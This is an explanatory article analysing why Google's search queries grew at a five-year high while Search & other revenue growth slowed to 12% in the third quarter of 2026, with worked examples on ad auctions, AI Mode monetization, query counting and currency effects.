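# Google's faster query growth and slower search revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026

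## How does Google earn money from a search?

Google Search, the world's most widely used search engine, is free to use. Its owner, Alphabet, earns money from it by selling advertising space beside the results. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported its figures for the third quarter (July to September). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries, or individual searches, were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

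People were searching more, while search revenue was growing more slowly than before. Both can happen at once because Google does not charge for searches. It charges advertisers, usually only when someone clicks an ad.

### From a query to a payment

When someone types a query, Google returns a page of links that its software ranks by estimated relevance. Websites pay nothing to appear in that ranking, and Google earns nothing when a user clicks one of the ranked links. Google may also place ads around these links, either as text links labeled "Sponsored" or as product listings with a picture and a price.

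Ads appear only if an advertiser wants the search. Advertisers traditionally told Google in advance which searches they wanted by listing keywords, such as "hiking boots", but they increasingly let Google's software find suitable queries. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that one such product, AI Max, matches advertisers with queries they had not been reaching before. Advertisers also set a bid, which is the most they will pay for one click, or give Google a target, such as a certain return on each dollar of advertising, and let its system choose the bid.

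Each time a query attracts bidders, Google runs an auction while the page loads. It considers both the bids and its estimate of how likely users are to click each ad, since it earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. As a simplified example, suppose two shops want the top position for "hiking boots". Shop A bids $4 per click, and Google expects 2% of users to click its ad, so showing that ad is worth up to 8 cents to Google ($4 × 0.02). Shop B bids only $3, but Google expects 4% of users to click, so its ad is worth up to 12 cents and takes the top position.

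Shop B pays just enough to stay ahead of Shop A, rather than its full $3. Its price per click is 8 cents divided by 4%, or $2. Economists call this design a generalized second-price auction. In practice, Google also ranks ads by their quality, the quality of the pages they link to, and the context of the search. It shows only ads that reach a minimum score, so a query can have willing bidders and still produce a page with no ads.

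Google usually earns money only if the user then clicks on an ad. Some ad formats charge for each showing instead, but search ads mostly charge by the click. Alphabet's filings include two measures of this step, paid clicks and cost-per-click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) quotes both from the company's quarterly report. Paid clicks are the number of times users click on an ad or engage with it in a comparable way. Cost-per-click is click-driven revenue divided by the number of paid clicks, or "the average amount we charge advertisers for each engagement by users".

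Here is the whole path for 1,000 queries. Every figure in the middle column is invented.

| Step | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 1,000 queries |
| Share of queries that show ads | 20% | 200 pages with ads |
| Share of those pages that lead to a paid click | 10% | 20 paid clicks |
| Average price of a click | $1.50 | $30 of revenue |

Thirty dollars over 1,000 queries is 3 cents per query. As a formula:

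revenue per query = share showing ads × click rate × price per click = 0.20 × 0.10 × $1.50 = $0.03

The 20% is at least plausible, since Google has said in past years that about four in five searches show no ads at the top of the page. Alphabet publishes total search revenue, but not the number of queries, the share of them that show ads, or the click rate. For clicks and the price per click, it publishes only the percentage change from a year earlier.

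The 3 cents is an average over queries that earn very different amounts. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 queries earn nothing and the other 20 earn $1.50 each, so the effect of extra searches on revenue depends on what people search for. Suppose the same users make 100 more searches for football scores and the heights of mountains, and no advertiser bids on any of them. Queries rise by 10%, revenue stays at $30, and revenue per query falls to about 2.7 cents, although advertisers pay the same prices for the same clicks. If the extra searches were for car insurance, which advertisers do bid on, revenue would probably rise too.

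Google makes the same distinction when it talks to investors. On the October 2025 call, Schindler said that overall queries were growing, "including commercial queries", roughly those where the user may be about to buy something. He linked that growth to more opportunities for monetization (how much advertising revenue a given amount of use brings in). Retail and financial services contributed most to search revenue growth in the quarter the call covered. Shops and lenders have a reason to pay for visitors who are already looking for boots or a mortgage.

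### What "Search & other" covers

Alphabet does not report revenue from search by itself. The line people usually call "search revenue" is Google Search & other, which includes ads on search results and on other Google properties, such as Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. Rijo points out that Alphabet's count of paid clicks has the same scope.

Alphabet reports revenue from Search & other separately from YouTube ads, ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps (Google Network), subscriptions, platforms and devices, and cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2025, Search & other brought in $56.6 billion, compared with $10.3 billion for YouTube ads, $7.4 billion for Network and $12.9 billion for subscriptions, platforms and devices. A year later, Search & other brought in $63.35 billion, about half of Alphabet's total revenue of $127.58 billion.

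The Search & other revenue line covers more than search, which makes it hard to work out how much Google earns from a search. If Google sold more ads in Maps, the line would rise without any change on the results page. Even if Alphabet published the number of search queries, dividing the whole line by that number would count revenue from Gmail ads as search revenue. Search presumably brings in most of the revenue, but Alphabet gives no split, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of a change of a few percentage points came from search itself.

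Search & other also measures revenue, not profit. Google pays phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine, and it pays the websites in its Network a share of the revenue from their ads. Alphabet calls these payments traffic acquisition costs, and they came to $14.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The company does not subtract them, or the cost of computing answers, from the revenue it reports. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google had cut the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch. That helps profit but does not affect whether Search & other grows by 12% or by 19%.

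Those percentages are year-over-year growth rates, which compare a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year so that seasonal swings such as holiday shopping do not distort the result. Growth in constant currency is what the rate would have been if exchange rates had not changed over that year. In the third quarter of 2025, for instance, Alphabet's total revenue rose 16%, or 15% in constant currency, because income in foreign currencies converted into more dollars than it would have a year earlier.

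### AI Overviews and AI Mode

In classic search, described so far, a query leads to a page of ranked links and sometimes ads. Google has since added two features that answer the query in text written by its Gemini AI models, and one changes the page much more than the other.

An AI Overview is a summary on an ordinary results page, usually near the top. The page still has ranked links below the summary, and it still has places for ads. Users do not have to request a summary, because Google's software selects which queries get one. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and extended them to many more countries that October, when Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* reported that they reached more than one billion users a month. By then, Google was already placing ads inside the overviews.

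AI Mode, which has its own tab in Google Search next to Images, Videos and Shopping, replaces the results page with a written answer. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Gemini breaks a user's question into many related searches and writes one answer from the results, with links to supporting pages. The user can then ask a follow-up question in the same session. People also seem to search differently in AI Mode, where the average search is three times as long as a traditional one, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026), a post by a Google vice president. Google launched AI Mode in the United States in May 2025 and by the end of October had rolled it out around the world in 40 languages.

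Google says that more than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews and more than 1 billion use AI Mode. Pichai (2026) gave both figures in May in *I/O 2026*, his speech at the company's developer conference, and Google repeated them in June in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. In July Pichai again put AI Mode above 1 billion. Press reports were still using the same figures in October 2026, so the figures are better read as minimums from the spring than as an up-to-date count.

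The monthly user counts are also a weaker measure of use than their size suggests. A monthly user may have used a feature only once in the month, and a person counts as a user of AI Overviews if a search happens to bring one up. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes that Google does not disclose how much the two audiences overlap, so the counts can't be added together. The closest thing to a measure of actual use comes from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic.

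*Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in its October 2026 data. AI Mode can therefore have a billion monthly users and still account for a fairly small share of searches. That share has been rising fast, though. Mohan wrote in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, which compounds to more than sixteenfold growth over four quarters.

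AI Overviews and AI Mode are getting harder to tell apart. In July Pichai said that Google had brought them together into "one seamless Search experience", and Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are turning into a single product. A user may start on a results page, read the overview and carry on in AI Mode, perhaps without noticing the change. Schindler told analysts in October that AI Mode makes less money than traditional search, so the change matters for Google's income.

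## What did Alphabet report, and what did Search Engine Journal make of it?

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported 12% revenue growth for Search & other, the slowest of the year. Revenue was $63.35 billion, but some outlets mistakenly printed $63.25 billion, including Slashdot in *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). The error is easy to miss because both amounts give 12% growth after rounding.

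### Six quarters of search revenue

| Quarter | Search & other revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $56.6 billion | 14.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $63 billion | 17% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $60 billion | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

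The 17% for the end of 2025 comes from Pichai's *Q4 earnings call*, and the 19% comes from his *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). The two amounts marked "about" were calculated by applying those growth rates to revenue a year earlier, which was $54.0 billion and $50.7 billion, respectively.

Search revenue growth sped up until the first quarter of 2026, then slowed in each of the next two quarters. Southern (2026) reported the second slowdown in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, published on results day by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers. Growth fell to 12%, which is poor compared with the previous three quarters but matches the rate in the second quarter of 2025.

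The slowdown looks more abrupt when each quarter is compared with the one before it. Search revenue rose by $2.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025, but by $0.1 billion at most between the same two quarters of 2026. If it had risen by $2.4 billion again, third-quarter revenue would have been about $65.7 billion, and yearly growth would have been about 16%. Most of the drop in yearly growth from 17% to 12% therefore reflects how little search revenue rose between the second and third quarters of 2026.

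Revenue was roughly $1.6 billion below analysts' expectations, according to Forrester (2026) in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, which Search Engine Journal later carried. That implies analysts expected about $65 billion, or growth of about 15%. They would then have expected search growth to slow by roughly two percentage points, when it actually slowed by five.

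The third quarter was also the second in a row in which search revenue fell short of estimates, as Forrester notes, citing CNBC. The first miss was only about 0.2%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Revenue Up 14.5% With Revenue Up 24%* (2026) compares second-quarter search revenue of $63.3 billion with an estimate of $63.4 billion and calls the two roughly in line. The third-quarter miss was about 2.5%, and only that one was large enough to suggest that analysts had misjudged the business.

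Although search revenue growth slowed, Alphabet's total revenue grew 25%, slightly faster than the 24% of the previous quarter, mainly because cloud computing revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua. Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell to about 64%, from 72% a year earlier, as Abu-Fadel (2026) calculates in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

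### What Pichai said about queries

Pichai said that Alphabet's AI investments were driving growth in search queries and that the year-over-year growth rate was the highest in five years.

Pichai was talking about the growth rate of queries, but Forrester's headline, "Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High", refers to their number. Read literally, it means that Google handled more queries than at any time in the past five years, which would be true every year for a service that grows every year. The error is confined to the headline, since the first sentence of the article correctly refers to the fastest growth in queries in five years.

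The second half of the headline, "Search Revenue Didn't Follow", needs a similar correction. Search revenue rose by about $6.8 billion over the year and was at or very near its highest level ever in dollars, but its growth did not speed up when query growth did.

Pichai compared this year's query growth with that of recent years but, as Abu-Fadel points out, gave no figure for it. If queries had been growing by 2% a year, growth of 3% would be enough to make it the fastest in five years. Nobody outside Google can therefore tell from Pichai's statement whether queries grew faster or slower than search revenue, which grew by 12%, its slowest rate of 2026.

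### What Schindler said about AI Mode

On the earnings call, Schindler gave several reasons why search revenue growth had slowed between the second and third quarters. The largest was exchange rates. Another was strong growth in AI Mode queries, which "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode."

Schindler did not say how much less AI Mode earns, or how much of the slowdown it caused. Abu-Fadel rightly warns against taking the remark to mean that AI Mode alone held search revenue growth to 12%.

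Low-earning queries also may not slow revenue growth, because an extra query that earns little still adds some revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 classic searches earn 3 cents each, or $30 in total, and that people then make 100 searches in AI Mode that earn 1 cent each. The effect on revenue depends on what those people would have done otherwise.

| | Classic searches | AI Mode searches | All queries | Revenue |
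|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $30.00 |
| All 100 AI Mode searches are extra | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | $31.00 |
| 50 are extra and 50 replace classic searches | 950 | 100 | 1,050 | $29.50 |

Revenue falls only in the last row, where some AI Mode searches replace searches that would have earned more. If Schindler meant that AI Mode reduced search revenue, some such replacement must be happening. That would fit with Pichai's statement to investors in July, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that AI Mode was driving "an incremental increase in Search queries overall", because total queries also rise in the last row.

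However, Schindler may have meant only that growth in AI Mode queries brought in less than the same growth in classic searches would have. In the second row, 100 more classic searches would have added $3, while the AI Mode searches added $1. An executive could fairly attribute the $2 difference to lower monetization, even though Google lost no existing revenue. The quoted words fit both readings, but the first means that AI Mode is reducing revenue from Google's existing business, while the second means that it is adding to that business more slowly than investors had hoped.

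### Forrester's argument

Search Engine Journal followed its news report with two more articles. Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, wrote on 30 October that the future Google described on the call could leave classic search on the margins. Duane Forrester, a columnist for the site, used that piece as the starting point for an article that appeared on Substack on 1 November and in Search Engine Journal on 5 November.

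Forrester writes that for two years people have relied on inferred numbers to argue over whether AI answers cut into search. Some came from click-through studies, which measure how often users click a link when an AI answer is on the page. Others came from panels, which estimate everyone's behavior from the recorded browsing of a sample of people, or from counts of visits from Google to a sample of websites. Many of the companies that produced these numbers had something to sell. In Forrester's view, the effect has now appeared in "a counted number, Google's own revenue line", and a Google executive has named AI Mode as a cause.

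This is a real improvement, but Forrester's phrase covers two kinds of evidence. The $63.35 billion is a counted number from Alphabet's accounts and does not depend on a sample. Alphabet either does not measure the effect of AI Mode or does not publish it, and total revenue can't show whether AI Mode took four points off search growth or half a point. The evidence linking AI Mode to the slowdown is Schindler's statement.

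Schindler's remark is good evidence for the direction of the effect, though not for its size. Google knows what each AI Mode query earns, and an executive has little reason to invent a weakness in a product the company is promoting. But it is also more comfortable to tell investors that a new product is growing too fast for its ads to keep up than that the company is losing advertisers or users.

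YouTube's ad revenue gives some reason to be careful about how much AI Mode may have slowed search revenue growth. YouTube ads brought in $11.2 billion in the third quarter, up about 9% from $10.3 billion a year earlier, after growing 13% in the second quarter. YouTube's ad growth therefore slowed by about four points, compared with five for search, even though AI Mode is part of Google Search and not YouTube. The two businesses differ, and the similar numbers may be partly a coincidence, but something other than AI Mode was evidently holding back Google's advertising that summer.

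The new evidence also concerns a narrower question than the one people had been arguing about. Click-through studies and visit counts mostly measure the traffic that websites get from Google. Those visits could collapse without reducing Google's revenue, which comes from ads. Schindler also spoke only of AI Mode, while much of the argument has been about AI Overviews, which reach far more people. Forrester says the quarter changes the quality of the evidence without settling the argument.

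The article's main thesis is that every reason Google gave for the slowdown is temporary except AI Mode. Forrester expects the others, such as exchange rates and the end of advertising around the football World Cup, to fade or reverse. But Google is expanding AI Mode, and the queries it adds earn less than classic search queries. Forrester calls this cause "structural" and expects the gap to widen every quarter until ads inside AI answers earn as much as ads in classic search.

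Forrester has good reason to expect AI Mode to keep growing, since Similarweb estimates that it accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October. But a lasting cause doesn't necessarily slow revenue growth forever, because yearly growth depends on what has changed since the year before. The next example uses invented figures and assumes that the total number of queries stays the same and that a classic search always earns 3 cents.

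| Year | AI Mode's share of queries | Revenue per AI Mode query | Average revenue per query | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | none | 3.00 cents | |
| 2 | 10% | 1.50 cents | 2.85 cents | −5% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.50 cents | 2.70 cents | −5% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.50 cents | 2.70 cents | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.25 cents | 2.85 cents | +6% |

AI Mode earns half as much per query as classic search in years 2, 3 and 4, but it slows revenue growth only in years 2 and 3, while its share is rising. In year 4, Google still earns less per query than it did at the start, but this no longer slows growth. In year 5, AI Mode still earns less than classic search, but it adds to growth because the gap has narrowed.

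So Forrester's thesis holds as long as AI Mode's share of queries rises quickly and its ads do not improve much. That could be several years or much less, since Google is working on the ads and extended them to ten more countries in the week of the results (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Forrester allows for this by saying that the gap widens only until the ads catch up, but the subtitle, which calls every reason "temporary except one", leaves that condition out.

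Forrester also discloses a business interest. He runs a company that measures how prominently brands and websites feature in AI answers, and he writes that the story "isn't neutral ground for me". Such a company has more to offer if its customers believe that search is moving into AI answers for good, which puts Forrester in much the same position as the vendors whose studies he treats with caution. His interest matters little for the revenue figures, which anyone can check against Alphabet's release. It matters more for the forecast that AI Mode's effect will keep growing while the others fade, because Google did not say that on the call and no published figure yet confirms it.

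## What does Google count as a query?

Forrester questions Google's explanation for slower revenue growth and writes that its claim about queries "deserves the same scrutiny". Google did not explain in its earnings remarks what counts as one query, and AI Mode has changed how many queries a person may need for the same task.

### What Google has said about query volume

Google has said repeatedly since spring 2025 that people are searching more. Some of its statements describe how many queries people make. Others describe growth over a year or a change in how fast queries are growing.

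| Date | What Google said | What the statement describes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google sees "overall query growth" | Growth |
| July 2025 | Overall and commercial queries are up on a year earlier | Growth |
| August 2025 | People are "searching more than ever" | Level |
| October 2025 | Queries grew faster than in the previous quarter | Change in the growth rate |
| April 2026 | Queries are "at an all time high" | Level |
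| July 2026 | Search usage hit an all-time high during the World Cup | Level at one moment |
| October 2026 | Queries are growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years | Growth rate |

None of these statements includes the number of queries or their growth rate. In March 2025, Google said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or roughly 14 billion a day, but a single rounded minimum isn't enough to calculate how fast queries are growing.

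Google issued the May 2025 statement in response to press reports of recent court testimony by Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, who said that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen for the first time. Google said that total queries from Apple's devices were rising, and that people were also searching in the Google app, by voice and with Google Lens, which searches from a photo. Both companies could have been right, because someone who switches from Safari to the Google app on the same iPhone still adds to Google's total.

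In July 2025 Google also said that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries, according to MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report*. Gadget Hacks' *Google Search Queries All Time High* adds that the 10% applies only to the types of search where overviews appear. The figure comes from an internal experiment that compared people who saw AI Overviews with people who did not, between September 2024 and April 2025. That comparison is better evidence than a rise over time, which could have many causes, but nobody outside Google has checked it. The effect on all searches would be smaller. If overviews appeared on a fifth of searches, for example, 10% more of those would add 2% to the total.

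Reid (2025) made the August claim as head of Google Search, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Reid also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" to websites. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected that this came with "No data, no definitions", and the same objection applies to Reid's claim about queries.

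In October 2025, Pichai said that query growth had sped up between the second and third quarters of that year, mainly because of AI Overviews and AI Mode, Search Engine Journal reported. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore measured against a quarter in which queries were already growing faster, and it was still the fastest in five years. That makes Pichai's latest claim somewhat more impressive, even without a number.

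Pichai said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that queries were at an all-time high. This is a weaker claim, since a growing service keeps setting records. *Google Says Search Hit All-Time Usage High During World Cup* (Southern, 2026) reports a still narrower record: Google executive Nick Fox said that usage peaked during Argentina's comeback win over Egypt. The match was in early July, so the tournament may have added some queries to the third quarter that had no equivalent a year earlier.

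### Follow-ups, photos and searches by software

Gadget Hacks points out that Google's earnings remarks don make clear whether each follow-up in an AI Mode conversation counts as a separate query. The best clue comes from Search Console, a Google tool that shows website owners which queries brought up their pages. Its help text says that users who ask a follow-up question in AI Mode "are essentially performing a new query", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* notes. Search Console has counted AI Mode in its totals since June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode now counts toward Search Console totals* (2025).

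This rule produces some strange queries. Search Engine Roundtable shows one website's list, which included "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing". When the website's owner asked about them, John Mueller of Google pointed to AI Mode. People who type "yes" are presumably accepting the AI's offer to continue. If Google counts those replies, it can raise the number of queries by ending more answers with a question.

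For GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Jan-Willem Bobbink looked for such replies in the Search Console data of 155 websites between June 2025 and September 2026. Bobbink reports that replies such as "yes please" grew 21-fold and follow-up questions such as "what about salary" grew 39-fold. Both started from a very low base because AI Mode was new when the study began. Search Console does not label AI Mode queries, so the method finds only those that make no sense outside a conversation. The study therefore shows that follow-ups are growing quickly, but not what share of all queries they make up.

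Search Console's rule does not prove that Google counts queries the same way for investors. Using two definitions would be odd, but the company has not said that it uses only one.

Google probably counts voice and image searches too, since it mentioned both when it described query growth in May 2025. Lumar, which makes software for checking websites, noted in 2018 that Search Console showed voice queries as ordinary queries. The question matters more now because more than one in six AI Mode searches in the United States use voice or images, according to Google. It is less clear how Google counts a combination, such as a photo of a lamp followed by a typed question about its price.

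Google's software also runs its own searches, including the related searches AI Mode makes to answer each question, but Google probably leaves these out of its query count. AI Mode searches are about 7% of the total. If each one set off ten more and Google counted them all, they would add nearly 70% to total queries, and Pichai could have announced a much larger increase.

Searches by agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, are harder to classify. Pichai said in July that Google was adding agents to Search. If someone asks an agent to look for a cheaper flight every morning for a month, Google could count one query or about 30.

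### How one purchase can be one, three or five queries

Suppose someone wants a quiet washing machine for less than $600. The table shows three ways to search for one.

| Method | What the person types | Queries if every entry counts | Queries if a conversation counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic search | "quiet washing machine", then a model's name with "review", then the same name with "price" | 3 | 3 |
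| One long question in AI Mode | "Which washing machine under $600 is the quietest, and who sells it?" | 1 | 1 |
| A conversation in AI Mode | "Which washing machines are quiet?", then "under $600", "which is most reliable?", "who sells it?" and "yes" | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that 100 people search for a washing machine each year. Last year they all used classic search and made 300 queries. This year 90 of them still use classic search and make 270 queries, while the other 10 have conversations in AI Mode. If every entry in those conversations counts as a query, the 10 people add 50 queries, and the total rises by 7% to 320. If they each ask one long question instead, they add only 10, and the total falls by 7% to 280.

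The same number of people wanted a washing machine in both years. The query count rose or fell only because some of them searched differently. If revenue had stayed the same, revenue per query would have moved in the opposite direction.

Real users do both. AI Mode questions are longer on average, so one question may replace several short ones. But follow-up queries in AI Mode have grown by more than 40%, according to the Google figures in CMSWire's *What Are 1 Billion Google AI Mode Users Searching For*. Google has not published the average number of queries in an AI Mode conversation, which would show whether AI Mode raises or lowers the count for a typical task.

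Advertisers can't work it out from their own data either. Google gives them a report of the search terms that led to their ads. *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) examined more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries. Either AI searches rarely show those advertisers' ads, or Google's reports don't show AI searches as people typed them.

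### Fewer searches per person

One outside measurement seems to contradict Google. Datos, which records the web browsing of tens of millions of desktop users, publishes a quarterly report with the audience research firm SparkToro. Their report on the last quarter of 2025 found that Google searches per user had fallen by nearly 20% in a year in the United States, but by only 2–3% in the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to PPC Land's *Traditional search holds steady while query language evolves* (2026).

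The size of the American fall depends on the months compared. *The State of Search in 2025*, by the British marketing agency Anicca, quotes the same report's averages of 120.74 searches per user in October 2024 and 103 in October 2025, a fall of about 15%. Anicca describes this as a return to normal.

The average can also differ widely from what a typical user does. American desktop users in the panel made an average of 126 Google searches a month in 2024, but the median was 53, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *1/3rd Don't Use Google Search (Web) All That Much*. A minority of very heavy searchers raises the average, so if they searched less, the average could fall a lot even if the typical user changed very little.

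Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's chief executive, suspects that AI answers satisfy people before they need "a second/third/fourth search". If so, most of those answers must have been AI Overviews, because AI Mode made up only 0.06% of American desktop activity in the panel in December 2025, compared with about 10% for traditional search. Fishkin's explanation also fits the gap between the United States and Europe, since Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States first.

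Chatbots may have replaced some searches as well. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht of people who began using a chatbot every week. These people's use of traditional search engines did not change for about five months, then declined to 21.7% below its earlier average. But chatbots do not easily explain why searches fell so much more in the United States. ChatGPT reached 34–46% of European desktop users in the Datos panel during 2025, compared with 25–37% of American users.

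People may simply have been doing less of everything on their desktop computers, perhaps because they had moved to their phones. In the same panel, traditional search made up 10.36% of American desktop activity at the end of 2024 and 10.21% a year later. If people had only cut back on searching, that share should have fallen much further. However, the share and the panel's other figure may not count searches in quite the same way.

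The panel could not have detected those people moving. It covers only desktop computers, and MediaPost notes that Datos tracks only activity in web browsers, so searches in the Google app are missing. The panel is also too imprecise to measure worldwide growth, because an error of even 5% would be enough to hide a year of modest growth. In March 2025, just after Google announced that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, SparkToro used the panel to estimate 5.9 trillion. Fishkin thought the two numbers confirmed that the panel was sound, but conceded that 5.9 trillion was probably a little high because Americans search more than most people.

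### How the total can still rise

People in the United States were searching less often on desktop computers, but they had not stopped using Google. More than 95% of American devices were still regularly used for traditional search, a share that had fallen by less than one percentage point in two and a half years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sparktoro Research*. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google, according to Southern's (2026) *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*.

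The number of users was nearly flat and each searched less, so total American desktop searches probably fell. Google's worldwide total could still rise, because those searches are only part of it. The next table uses a share of one-tenth purely as an example.

| | A year ago | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop searches in the United States | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| All other Google searches | 90 | 95 | +6% |
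| Total | 100 | 103 | +3% |

The other searches would need to grow by only a little over 2% to offset the fall. They include searches on phones, in the Google app, and from countries such as India, where many people are still coming online.

The Datos figures also stop well before the quarter Pichai was describing. A later edition of the report, covered by PPC Land (2026), runs to March 2026, when AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter. Some of the record growth may therefore have come from follow-ups in AI Mode, and some from new users or from people searching more on their phones. Google has not said how much came from each, but a follow-up of "yes" is unlikely to attract as many advertisers as a new search for a washing machine.

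## How much of the slowdown do Google's reasons explain?

AI Mode was one of five reasons that Google's executives gave for slower growth in search revenue. According to Forrester, Schindler named it on the earnings call along with exchange rates, the end of World Cup advertising, and lower spending by some Asia-Pacific retailers after the European Union ended a duty exemption for cheap imports. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that search was being compared with a much stronger period a year earlier.

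Search revenue's yearly growth fell by five percentage points between the second and third quarters, from 17% to 12%. One point of third-quarter growth is worth about $570 million, because revenue was $56.6 billion a year earlier. Schindler called exchange rates the largest driver, but as Forrester points out, he ranked the causes without giving their sizes.

### Exchange rates

If a click in Germany costs €1 and the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.14, Google reports 5% less revenue from that click, although the advertiser pays the same price.

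Forrester estimates the effect by comparing the whole company's growth as reported with its growth in constant currency.

| Quarter | Growth as reported | Growth in constant currency | Effect of exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 24% | 23% | Added about one point |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 25% | 25% | Close to zero |

Ashkenazi described exchange rates as a slight headwind in the third quarter, so they probably subtracted a fraction of a point from growth, after adding about a point earlier. Forrester puts the swing at "a point or two at most" for the company and assumes that search was affected about as much. On that basis, exchange rates explain one to two points of the five-point slowdown.

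The quarter-to-quarter figures also suggest that exchange rates explain only part of the slowdown. Alphabet's total revenue rose 6% between the second and third quarters, or 7% in constant currency. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* that search revenue was $63.27 billion in the second quarter. It rose by only about $80 million in the third. If exchange rates also reduced search growth by one percentage point, search revenue would have risen by about $0.7 billion without that effect, still far less than the $2.4 billion rise between the same two quarters of 2025.

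The estimate is uncertain for search because Alphabet gives no constant-currency figure for it, and search may be more exposed to currency swings than the company as a whole. Cloud computing brought in about 24% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter. If every cloud customer paid in dollars, an extreme assumption, the whole currency effect would fall on the other 76%, and an effect of one to two percentage points would become 1.3 to 2.6 points. Alphabet also uses financial contracts to protect itself against currency swings, but it records their gains and losses separately from search revenue, so they can reduce the effect on the company's total revenue without reducing the effect on search revenue.

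Rounding adds more uncertainty. Before rounding, growth rates reported as 24% and 23% could differ by almost two points, and two rates reported as 25% could differ by almost one. The swing for the whole company could be nearly three points, so Forrester's "at most" is too strong.

Cost-per-click is a separate check on the effect of exchange rates, because a stronger dollar lowers the dollar price of foreign clicks. Rijo reports that cost-per-click rose 4% in both the third quarter and the first nine months of the year. Allowing for rounding, its growth slowed by at most about 1.5 points between the first half and the third quarter. Exchange rates could have had a larger effect only if something else was pushing prices up at the same time.

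Growth in paid clicks slowed much more. It was 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the nine months, which implies about 12% or 13% in the first half. Exchange rates change how many dollars Google receives for a click but have little effect on how many people click. One to two points is therefore still a sensible estimate of currency's contribution to the slowdown, most of which needs another explanation.

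### The EU's parcel rule

The EU used to let parcels worth up to €150 enter without customs duty. This helped online retailers such as Temu and Shein, which send cheap goods directly from Asia to European customers. In December 2025, EU governments agreed to charge €3 for each type of item in such a parcel from 1 July 2026, the first day of the third quarter. The timing fits Schindler's explanation, as does the fact that a €3 charge on a €10 product leaves less money for advertising.

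The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because Google's loss can differ from the amount that retailers stop spending. Suppose three shops compete for one ad position and would pay Google up to 12, 8 and 6 cents, on average, each time their ad appears. The top shop wins and pays just enough to beat the second, which is about 8 cents. If the top shop leaves, the second wins and pays about 6 cents, so Google loses 2 cents even though the shop that left was paying 8. If the second shop leaves instead, the top shop has to beat only the third, so Google also loses 2 cents, even though the shop that left was paying nothing.

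The United States set a precedent when it ended its own exemption for goods from China in May 2025 and for goods from everywhere else that August. Schindler had told investors in April to expect a slight headwind from Asia-Pacific retailers, but search growth rose from 12% in the second quarter to 14.5% in the third.

That suggests a modest effect in 2026 too, but in 2025 a retailer facing higher costs in the United States could move its advertising to Europe. By the summer of 2026, neither market offered the exemption. The European change would have had to cost Google about $570 million in three months to reduce search revenue growth by one percentage point, and Google has published nothing that shows whether the loss was close to that.

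### The World Cup

Schindler said that spending by media and entertainment companies returned to normal after the World Cup had raised it in the second quarter. A streaming service might, for instance, have bought ads on searches for where to watch a match. This explains the second quarter's high growth more than the third quarter's low growth. If the tournament added one point to the second quarter's 17% growth, search would otherwise have grown 16%, and the slowdown would have been smaller.

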